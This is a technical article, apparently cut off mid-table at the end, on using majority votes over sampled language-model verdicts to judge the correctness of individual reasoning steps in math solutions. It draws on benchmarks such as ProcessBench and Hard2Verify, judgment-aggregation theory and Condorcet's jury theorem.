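# Majority agreement across sampled judgments as a signal of correct reasoning steps

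## Steps, verdicts and the idea of voting on them

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before it states an answer. Each line of algebra, or claim with its justification, is a step, and the whole sequence of steps is a trace. A verifier is a model that reads a trace and returns a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", on a single step or on the whole trace. Because a model's output varies between runs, a user can sample several verdicts on the same step and take the majority. Researchers have used such majorities to filter solutions and to label training data, with results that range from clear gains to almost none.

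### Right answers from wrong steps

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The problem concerns a six-sided die. It asks for the gap, in percentage points, between the chance that a single roll exceeds 3 and the chance that two successive rolls both come up even. In substance, the model's trace runs:

1. Two of the six outcomes are greater than 3, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.
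2. Three of the 36 outcomes for two rolls are both even (2-4, 4-6, 6-2), so the probability is 3/36, or 1/12.
3. The difference is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, so the answer is 25%.

The final answer is correct, but the first two steps are wrong. Three faces exceed 3, so the first probability should be 1/2, and nine ordered pairs have two even numbers, so the second should be 1/4. The trace's figures are each too small by 1/6, and these errors cancel in the subtraction, so checking only the final answer would not catch them.

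Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a flawed step become common as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts read solutions with correct final answers and found a flawed step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share was 18.8% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and on two olympiad-level sets it was 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). The models that wrote these solutions are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the share rose with difficulty for every model that the experts' labels covered.

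Flawed working also matters in training. *PRIME* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one rewarded for a correct final answer alone and the other only if a separate model also judged its working sound. The extra requirement raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 41.7%, which the paper attributes to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so only their steps can be checked.

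### Sampling and self-consistency

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every candidate token, then picks each candidate with probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all candidates, where T is a number called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores one unit higher. The model picks "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any token and follow different lines of reasoning from there, so one model can produce many votes.

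Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method for final answers, which they called self-consistency. They sampled 40 solutions per problem at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most common answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to its solution did no better (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

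To explain this, they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. They also found that on GSM8K the fraction of samples behind the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and proposed it as a measure of uncertainty. For verdicts on a step, the corresponding fraction is the vote share, which is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority. The GSM8K finding concerns answers, so it does not establish whether the vote share carries the same information.

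### Answers, next steps and verdicts

A system can use voting to choose the final answer, as in self-consistency. It can also use voting to choose the next step, by sampling several candidates and continuing from the most common one, or to decide whether an existing step is correct.

Voting on what to write next is difficult because two steps may make the same claim in different words. Wang and colleagues noted that open-ended text would need some measure of whether two outputs agree or contradict each other. Verdicts on existing steps don't need such a measure because every sample ends in one of two words. Step-level voting takes a separate majority on each step of a trace, while outcome-level voting takes one majority on whether the whole trace is correct.

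The two-word format makes counting easy but removes a protection that answer voting enjoys. Suppose 14 of 40 sampled answers give the correct value, 18, and the other 26 scatter over nine wrong values, none with more than five votes. Then 18 wins with 35% of the vote. Now suppose 40 verdicts on a flawed step, of which 14 detect the flaw. The other 26 have nowhere to scatter. They all say "correct", and the flawed step passes by 26 to 14. If each verdict has only a 35% chance of being right, further votes make the wrong majority more certain. (Wrong answers do not always scatter either: one misread word in a problem can send most samples to the same wrong number.)

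Results in the self-consistency paper fit this account, though they concern answers to questions rather than verdicts on steps. Voting raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, the weakest model in the study, from 4.1% under greedy decoding to 7.3% on GSM8K problems. On a task with two possible answers, whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, voting raised the same model's accuracy only from 50.4% to 50.5%. Stronger models gained up to 4.5 points on the coin task, and PaLM-540B rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. So voting can work with two options if a single judgment is usually right. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of possible answers.

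### From voting on answers to voting on verdicts

In 2023, Ling and colleagues applied majority voting to individual steps. They first had GPT-3.5 judge whole traces, and it accepted 97% of valid traces but rejected only 7% of flawed ones. They suspected that irrelevant material was interfering with the judgments, so they designed a format called Natural Program, in which the solver numbers the facts in the question and cites the facts and earlier steps that each step relies on. The verifier then receives one step with only its cited premises and ends its reply with "yes" or "no". Across six datasets, this lowered the acceptance of valid traces to 85% but raised the rejection of flawed ones to 54%.

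Ling and colleagues used voting twice, first to judge steps and then to choose the final answer. For each problem they sampled ten traces, and for each step of each trace they sampled three verdicts and took the majority. Only traces whose steps all passed could vote on the final answer, and if none survived, the system could answer "unknown". This filtering slightly lowered final-answer accuracy, which is a drawback only if the final answer is all one wants. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the removal of traces like the one about the die, which had reached correct answers despite flawed steps.

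On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, going from one verdict per step to ten raised the acceptance of valid traces from 86% to 92%. The rejection of flawed traces rose from 38% to 40%, a difference of one trace, since each dataset had 50 flawed traces. Most of the improvement in catching errors had come from showing the verifier less material at a time.

A year later Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models specifically to verify. Earlier trained verifiers had mostly returned a bare score. Theirs, called GenRM, writes out a verification rationale, reaches the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and assigns a probability to "Yes". Since one rationale may itself contain a mistake, they sampled K of them, normally 32, and averaged:

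score = (1/K) × the sum, over the K rationales, of the probability of "Yes" after that rationale.

The "majority voting" used with GenRM verifiers averages the probability of "yes" across sampled rationales, so a low-probability "yes" counts for less than a high-probability one. It scores whole solutions rather than individual steps, and was used to rank candidate solutions. When a GenRM verifier picked the best of several solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Averaging over as few as two sampled rationales worked better than using a single greedy one.

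In one of their examples, a solution to a problem about a line simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, where the constant should be −13. The averaged score was 0.438, which is on the correct side of one half by only a small margin. The printed rationale identifies the error exactly.

### Pass rate, catch rate and balanced F1

A verifier can fail by rejecting sound steps or by accepting flawed ones, and one accuracy figure hides which. The pass rate is the probability that a verdict accepts a step that is in fact correct. The catch rate is the probability that a verdict rejects a step that is in fact flawed. Balanced F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

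balanced F1 = 2 × pass rate × catch rate / (pass rate + catch rate).

The table applies these definitions to two OpenAI models that *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested on 1,080 correct and 780 flawed steps. The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Flawed steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Pass rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
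|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,019 | 61 | 166 | 614 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,061 | 19 | 670 | 110 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 |

GPT-4.1 judges the steps with 63% accuracy, barely better than the 58% a program would get by accepting every step. That program would score zero on balanced F1.

GPT-4.1's profile is typical of weak verifiers. Across the models in the study, those with lower balanced F1 tended to have catch rates closer to zero and pass rates closer to 100%. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call such verifiers under-critical and note the same leniency when models check their own work or that of stronger models. If a verifier usually judges a flawed step to be correct, a majority vote over its verdicts will usually do the same.

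Papers use different names for these rates. When "correct" is the positive class, the pass rate is called the true positive rate and the catch rate the true negative rate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead treats "flawed" as the positive class and reports precision and recall. Its recall is the catch rate, but its precision is the share of rejections that are justified. For GPT-5 in the table, precision would be 614 out of 675, or 91%. An ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is therefore not comparable with balanced F1.

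None of these measures covers the reasons behind a verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, also scored verifiers on whether their rationale and location of the error agreed with expert annotations. On that stricter test, the average catch rate fell by 12.3 points. Some correct rejections had rested on the wrong objection, and a vote would count them the same as the others.

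### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Testing a verifier requires solutions in which people have already marked the errors. ProcessBench contains 3,400, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and a language model then adjusted the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph held one complete step. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest flawed step in each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were dropped during annotation, mostly because no three experts agreed. The labels therefore also depend on agreement among judges, and the dataset lacks many of the solutions on which experts disagreed.

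A verifier on ProcessBench must return the index of the first flawed step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. For the die trace, the correct answer is 0, the first step. Zheng and colleagues did not label the steps after the first error because it is debatable whether those steps are correct. In the die trace, for example, the subtraction is valid arithmetic on wrong inputs. A verifier is credited with catching an error only if it names the exact step, which is a stricter standard than the catch rate for single steps.

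The study sampled each open general-purpose model eight times and took a majority vote on the index. This is a hybrid of the two kinds of voting. Samples that report an error can place it at different positions, just as wrong answers can differ, but samples that miss the error all return −1.

Hard2Verify uses harder problems. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 of them from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and took solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. After filtering, 200 responses with 1,860 steps remained. Most of the responses (78.5%) answer open-ended questions. A team of 52 annotators labelled every step, and each response went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours in all.

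Under the strict labelling rule, a step that rests on an earlier mistake counts as flawed even if its own logic is sound, so all three steps of the die trace would be labelled flawed. One early mistake can therefore produce a long run of flawed steps, and a verifier that finds the mistake and follows its consequences gets credit for every step in the run.

The benchmark has three tasks: labeling every step, judging whether a response is free of flawed steps, and identifying the first flawed step. GPT-5 had balanced F1 scores of 85.8, 89.5 and 69.7 respectively, so a score means little unless the task is given. The whole-response scores also rest on few flawless responses. The reported percentages correspond to 42 out of 200, so one response changes the share of flawless responses judged correctly by more than two points.

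Hard2Verify is much harder than ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (one trained to score each step of a trace), scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify at identifying the first flawed step. Newer general-purpose models also make errors on Hard2Verify. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which did not use ProcessBench because its traces are much shorter, used its own prompt and reported a step-level balanced F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it marked a step as flawed, but it found only 62.5% of the flawed steps.

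## Drawing the votes and counting them step by step

Voting on steps involves five operations: splitting the trace into steps, writing the prompt, sampling N sets of verdicts, extracting the verdicts from the replies, and counting them. Each involves a choice that can change the result. For example, two reasonable ways of counting can give opposite decisions on the same replies.

### Splitting the trace

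The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to have the solver mark them. Pandit and colleagues told the models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions to enclose each step in tags, and later discarded responses made up of a few long, dense steps. If a trace is continuous text, a model can insert the breaks afterwards. The node-wise consistency verification method in *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits any step that makes several claims into single assertions, or nodes.

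Short steps are easier to judge and make it possible to locate an error more precisely, but the verifier must then get more verdicts right. Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent. It will accept every step of a sound 10-step trace 82% of the time, but every step of a sound 40-step trace only 45% of the time. Each claim should also stay in the same step as its justification, since otherwise the verifier may object that the claim has no support.

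Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, check a solution in pieces of several sizes. A model divides the solution into halves and then quarters. The verifier looks for errors in the whole, in each half and in each quarter, with the full solution in view every time.

### One call for the trace or one for each step

A single call can return a verdict on every step. With the Hard2Verify prompt, the reply ends with a list of yeses and noes, one per step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) have the verifier comment on each step, mark it correct or incorrect, and finish with a verdict on the whole solution. Collecting 16 votes on every step of a ten-step trace this way takes 16 calls, compared with 160 if each step is checked separately. The drawback is that earlier verdicts in a reply influence later ones, because the verifier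 has already written its labels for steps 1 to 5 when it labels step 6.

NCV uses separate calls. For each node, the verifier receives the problem and the nodes that have already passed, and it replies in at most four tokens. A majority of three replies decides whether the node passes, and checking stops at the first node that fails. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. One judgment of the whole trace scored a balanced F1 of 45.2, and a majority of three scored 48.3. One short verdict per node scored 54.9, and three per node scored 61.4. Splitting the trace raised the score more than voting did, although voting helped more when each node was judged separately.

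The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's main results list 69.0 for three short verdicts per node, but its ablation lists that score for a slower version that reasons at length about each node. Other models gained less. Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3 with NCV, compared with 61.2 with eight votes on the whole trace, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 with both. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-72B located more first errors with NCV (44.8%, up from 38.7%) but accepted fewer flawless solutions (74.3%, down from 92.6%).

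Judging step by step did not help with a stronger verifier. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 429 expert-graded competition proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, divided each proof into steps, then judged each step in a separate call with that step highlighted. A proof passed only if all its steps did. They compared this with judging each proof as a whole, using a majority of five for both methods.

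| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct | All proofs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 78.5% | 73.6% | 89.1% |
| Step by step | 36.4% | 89.4% | 85.1% |

These figures imply catch rates of about 92% for the whole-proof judge and 99% for the stepwise one, so there were few errors left for the stepwise judge to find. Mahdavi and colleagues think that requiring every step to pass caused many false rejections. That is plausible, since a verifier that accepts 90% of sound steps would pass only 35% of sound ten-step proofs.

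Checking piece by piece seems to have made both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B stricter. Qwen2.5-72B had been missing most first errors, so the change helped it slightly. GPT-OSS-120B already caught most flawed proofs, so the change mainly made it reject more correct ones.

Decomposition can also work with newer verifiers if something filters the objections. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The verifier checks one module at a time and assumes the results that module cites are correct. In a final call, a model reads all the objections and decides which original steps they invalidate. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the method found about as many flawed steps as a judge of the whole proof and flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. The method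 did worse without the final call. Grading each original step in its own call also did worse than the full method, whether or not the verifier could see the rest of the solution.

One call that labels every step is therefore the sensible default for a verifier that already catches most errors. If the verifier misses most errors, a separate call for each step is worth trying, provided the evaluation also measures how many sound traces the verifier then rejects.

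### Writing the prompt

Researchers can prompt a judge to label every step or to give only the position of the first error. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts on locating the first error, deriving its position from the labels when the judge labeled every step. With per-step labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 rose from 52.46 to 62.78, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.18 to 33.55. Of 23 models, 12 improved and 11 got worse. The table shows what changed for three of them, with the rates for per-step labels calculated from the paper's averages.

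| Verifier | Flawless responses accepted: first-error prompt → per-step labels | First errors located: first-error prompt → per-step labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% → 85.7% | 62.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% → 81.0% | 52.5% → 51.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% → 97.6% | 30.4% → 20.3% |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a verifier inspect each one more closely, which helps models that can do this well. GPT-5 fits this explanation, since it found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. But Gemini 2.5 Pro found no more errors than before and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. Seed-OSS-36B also became more lenient, but it was already too lenient. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each verifier.

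Voting is a separate reason to prefer per-step labels. If a sample reports only the first error, it contains no verdict on later steps, so those steps get fewer votes.

The prompt must also specify whether to apply Hard2Verify's strict rule to steps that rest on an earlier mistake. The strict rule suits a user who wants to know which results are safe to use, while judging each step on its own merits suits someone who wants to repair the trace, because only the steps that need rewriting fail. If the prompt doesn't specify this, samples may follow different rules, and the count would mix answers to two different questions.

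The strictness of the prompt matters even more. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, another open Alibaba model, several prompts for judging 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, and took the majority of five judgments each time. With a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench, only 18.28% of the proofs it accepted were correct. This rose to 57.58% with GIMO, a prompt taken from a system for solving olympiad problems. GIMO tells the verifier to accept a solution only if every step has a rigorous justification, and to quote each passage it objects to. The share of correct proofs accepted fell only modestly, from 99.9% to 87.1%. With the same change of prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 41.8% to 94.1%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell much further, from 95.5% to 45.1%.

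It is less clear whether the stricter prompt made the verifier better at checking the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues also ran the prompts on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions ended in the right answer. With the stricter prompt, the share of Qwen3-30B's accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 58.2% to 64.9%, and the verifier rejected 84% of the solutions with the right answer. Some of those rejections may be fair, as with the die trace. Training the verifier on graded proofs likewise improved its verdicts on proofs without a clear gain on numerical answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the trained verifier had mostly learned to notice missing justifications.

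Voting cannot correct for a prompt that makes the verifier too lenient, so it makes sense to compare prompts on a few dozen labelled traces before running a large vote.

### Sampling and reading the replies

Voting needs a temperature above zero. Mahdavi and colleagues used 1.0 for GPT-OSS models, 0.6 for Qwen models and 0.7 for others. The models' developers recommend the GPT-OSS and Qwen values, so these are reasonable starting points, but they may not produce the best votes.

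The votes can also come from several models. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different judges to pick the best of eight proofs, and the combined scores generally did no better than the best single judge. The exception was a combination that included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test. Because the experiment only tested choosing among proofs, it does not show whether combining different models helps when judging individual steps.

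Some replies will be unusable. A reply may hit its length limit before reaching a verdict, or it may list nine verdicts for a ten-step trace. In the second case, nobody can tell which step the verifier skipped, so the whole list has to be discarded.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, counts invalid replies in the total but not as votes for any label. A label wins only with more than half of all replies; otherwise the vote returns no decision. Suppose five replies on a step include two verdicts of "correct", one of "incorrect" and two that are unreadable. The step is undecided under this rule, but would pass by 2 to 1 if the unreadable replies were dropped.

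The stricter rule is safer for steps because failures may not be random. A verifier is more likely to reach its output limit on a long or difficult trace, where a wrong acceptance is also more likely. However, the stricter rule lowers coverage. An odd number of samples prevents ties only if every reply is readable, so the procedure also needs a tie rule fixed in advance. Pandit and colleagues broke ties arbitrarily, but treating a tie as no decision is more cautious when deciding whether to accept a trace.

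### When every step passes and the trace fails

Suppose five samples judge each step of a four-step trace on its own merits. One flags step 2, one flags step 3, one flags step 4, and two flag nothing.

| Sample | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect |
| B | correct | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
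| C | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| D | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| E | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Correct–incorrect | 5–0 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 2–3 |

Outcome-level voting rejects the trace by 3 to 2. Step-level voting passes step 1 unanimously and each of the other steps by 4 to 1, so the trace passes. A vote on the position of the first error, as in ProcessBench, would also pass it, because "no error" has two votes and each flagged step has only one.

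This conflict is called the discursive dilemma in judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups combine yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires that a valid contract existed and that the defendant broke it. Suppose the first of three judges accepts both points, the second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Each point has a 2–1 majority in favour, yet two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in legal decisions in 1986 as the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit treated it mathematically in 2002.

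The two ways of counting votes on a trace correspond to two standard procedures in judgment aggregation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines the premise-based procedure as a majority vote on each premise, followed by whatever conclusion the accepted premises imply. Step-level voting works this way, with the steps as premises and "the trace is correct" as the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure, like outcome-level voting, puts only the conclusion to a vote and leaves the premises undecided. According to *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), that may be enough for a court but is unacceptable as a general method. It also doesn't show which step to repair.

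Step-level voting can pass a trace that outcome-level voting rejects, but never the reverse. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that a conclusion that wins a direct vote also wins under the premise-based rule. If more than half the samples accept the whole trace, those same samples accept each of its steps, so every step has a majority too.

This guarantee requires each sample's overall verdict to match its labels. Rahman and colleagues' prompt ends with the question of whether the answer is correct, and for the die trace a verifier could consistently flag the first two steps and still reply "yes". Deriving the overall verdict from the labels is safer, because a sample then rejects the trace exactly when it flags a step.

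A step-level count can miss a unanimous rejection. If the five samples flag steps 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, all of them reject the trace, but no step has more than two votes against it. Longer traces have more steps among which the votes can be split.

Scattered objections may be false alarms or may include a real error that most samples missed. Suppose five independent samples check a ten-step trace, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any given sound step. If the trace is sound, outcome-level voting rejects it 77% of the time and step-level voting 8%. If one step contains a flaw that each sample has a 35% chance of detecting, the rates rise to 89% and 29%, so outcome-level voting rejects most traces whether or not they are sound, while step-level voting misses most of the flawed ones.

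The result changes again if a step that rests on an earlier mistake also counts as incorrect. Suppose each step in the four-step example builds on the one before. Sample A now flags steps 2, 3 and 4, sample B flags 3 and 4, and sample C flags only 4. Step 4 fails by 3 to 2, and the trace is flawed under both rules. But step 4 is also the first step to fail, although only one sample located the original error there. When each step builds on the one before, step-level voting places the error at the median of the positions the samples chose, with "no error" counted as later than any step.

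### What to do when the objections scatter

When the two counts disagree, the user should treat the trace as unresolved. Rejecting it outright could throw away a sound trace because of unrelated false alarms, while accepting it would ignore the fact that most samples found something wrong. (The any-objection rule, which rejects on a single objection, would reject it too.)

The next task is to read the objections. Two samples may describe the same flaw but attach it to different steps, such as the step where a claim first appears and the step where the argument uses it. Those objections should be counted together, and their total may already be a majority.

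If the objections are different, each should get its own vote. OSVerify, a method by Nie and colleagues, does this. After the search for errors, a validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator runs 16 times on each objection, and the method rejects the solution if the share of votes confirming any one objection reaches a set threshold. In the four-step example, the three objections would receive 48 votes. The 16 samples for each objection would all answer the same narrow question, so several samples would no longer need to find a real error independently.

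Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with 16 votes on the whole solution, using GPT-OSS-120B for both. They set the thresholds so that each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. OSVerify raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.4% to 70.4% on Putnam competition problems, from 69.2% to 84.7% on Hard2Verify and from 35.9% to 58.0% on a set of research problems. They chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, so performance on new problems may be lower. Part of the gain comes from a more thorough search for errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second vote.

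An option that takes less compute is to have the model compare the judgments it has already produced. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that the real mistake often appeared in at least one of the sampled judgments, even when it was absent from the others. They showed GPT-OSS-120B all its judgments of a proof, had it choose the best one, and took a majority vote over five such choices. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 46.3% to 54.5%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 99.2% to 91.2%.

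If neither check is practical, the choice depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof should hold off on accepting it and send it to a human reader with the list of objections. For labelling individual steps as training data, the step-level majority is the natural choice, and Rahman and colleagues got slightly better results with it than with outcome-level voting. In either case, the vote shares on disputed steps are worth keeping, because a label of "correct" alone would hide the objections.

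## What a vote count says about whether a step is correct

When eight of nine sampled verdicts accept a step, the probability that the step is correct depends on the verifier's error rates, how common flawed steps are, and whether the verdicts tend to be wrong on the same steps. The usual starting point for analyzing such votes is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

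### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose N voters answer a question with one right and one wrong answer, where N is odd so that ties cannot occur. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and the votes are independent: knowing that some voters were right or wrong gives no information about the others. The probability that a particular group of h voters is right and everyone else is wrong is p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h). There are C(N, h) such groups, where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters from N. The majority is right whenever h is more than half of N, so the probability of a right majority is

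M(N, p) is the sum of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h) over every h from (N + 1)/2 to N.

For three voters with p = 0.8, this gives 3 × 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.512 = 0.896. By Condorcet's theorem, as N grows, M(N, p) rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

The reason becomes clear if two votes join an existing N. They can change the result only if the first N votes were as close as possible. If the wrong side leads by one, both new votes must be right to overturn it. If the right side leads by one, both must be wrong. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, writes the net effect as

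M(N + 2, p) − M(N, p) = C(N, (N + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((N + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so its sign determines whether extra votes help. The majority of an odd number of votes, three or more, is therefore more likely to be right than a single vote if p is between 1/2 and 1, and less likely if p is between 0 and 1/2. If p is exactly 0, 1/2 or 1, the probability is the same. If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it, so ten votes are no better than nine.

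The number of votes needed depends heavily on how far p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is above one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a standard bound, under which the chance that the majority of N votes is wrong is at most exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²) when p is above one half. By this bound, guaranteeing 99.9% accuracy takes about 1,400 votes at p = 0.55, but only 23 at p = 0.9. The bound overestimates the number needed, and nine votes are enough at p = 0.9.

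### A verifier has two accuracies

Condorcet's theorem uses a single probability, p, that a juror is right, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A verifier's pass rate on sound steps usually differs from its catch rate on flawed ones, so we have to apply the theorem to each kind of step separately. For example, a verifier might have a pass rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.4. We assume for now that its votes are independent.

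| Votes | Sound steps the majority accepts | Flawed steps the majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 15.4% |

Nine votes raise the pass rate to 0.999 but lower the catch rate to 0.27. Voting amplifies the existing leniency, and balanced F1 falls from 55 to 42. Ordinary accuracy would not show this decline. If one step in five is flawed, accuracy rises from 80% with a single vote to 85% with a majority of nine, because sound steps are common enough for the gain on them to outweigh the loss on flawed steps.

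*Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version of the theorem that treats guilt and innocence separately. It requires each judge to be right more often than not when the defendant is guilty and also when the defendant is innocent, so a good average across the two cases is not enough.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 catches more than half of the flawed steps (78.7%) and GPT-4.1 catches far fewer than half (14.1%). If every flawed step were equally hard for a given model, a majority vote over nine independent judgments would raise GPT-5's catch rate to 97.5% and lower GPT-4.1's to 0.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

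### From a vote count to a probability

The rates in the table are the probabilities of a vote result when the step is already known to be correct or incorrect. A user knows the votes and needs the probability that the step is correct. Bayes' theorem relates these probabilities.

Let f be the base rate of flawed steps, a the pass rate and c the catch rate, and suppose k of N verdicts accept the step. A sound step produces that count with probability C(N, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(N − k). A flawed step produces it with probability C(N, k) × (1 − c)^k × c^(N − k). Dividing the first by the second cancels C(N, k), and multiplying by the odds before the vote gives

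odds that the step is correct = (1 − f)/f × (a/(1 − c))^k × ((1 − a)/c)^(N − k).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and rejects 40% of incorrect ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so one rejection more than cancels three acceptances. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

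An acceptance is informative whenever the pass rate a and the catch rate c add up to more than 1. Aksu contrasts this with majority voting, where the critical value is one half. The example verifier meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one, so its votes contain useful information about flawed steps, but deciding by simple majority makes poor use of it. The evidence favours correctness only when more than about 77% of verdicts accept, so a threshold other than one half would work better for this verifier.

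The margin, or difference in votes between the two sides, can mislead in the same way. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, showed that if the two accuracies are equal, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin. A jury split 507 to 493 then gives stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. List also showed that this fails when the accuracies differ. With the example verifier, a 2–0 vote for acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.25, but a 5–3 vote, with the same margin, multiplies them by 0.12.

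Some dissent is normal even when the majority is almost certain to be right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side in 61% of cases. As votes accumulate, the share accepting a step approaches the verifier's probability of accepting that step, not 100%. For the example verifier, this is about 90% for a sound step and 60% for a flawed one. With enough votes, these shares are easy to tell apart, even though both are majorities for "correct".

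Keeping only the majority verdict discards this information. Suppose again that 20% of steps are flawed. After a single acceptance by the example verifier, the chance that the step is correct is 85.7%. If the user knows only that a majority of nine votes accepted it, the chance drops slightly to 84.5%, because the majority accepts so many flawed steps. After a single rejection, there is a 50% chance that the step is flawed, and a majority rejection raises this to 98.7%. With a lenient verifier, majority voting therefore makes rejections far more trustworthy but does not improve acceptances.

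### The same count at different base rates

The first factor in the odds formula, (1 − f)/f, does not depend on the verifier. The table gives the probability that a step is correct at three base rates, with the same verifier and independent votes as before.

| Accept–reject | 2% of steps flawed | 20% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
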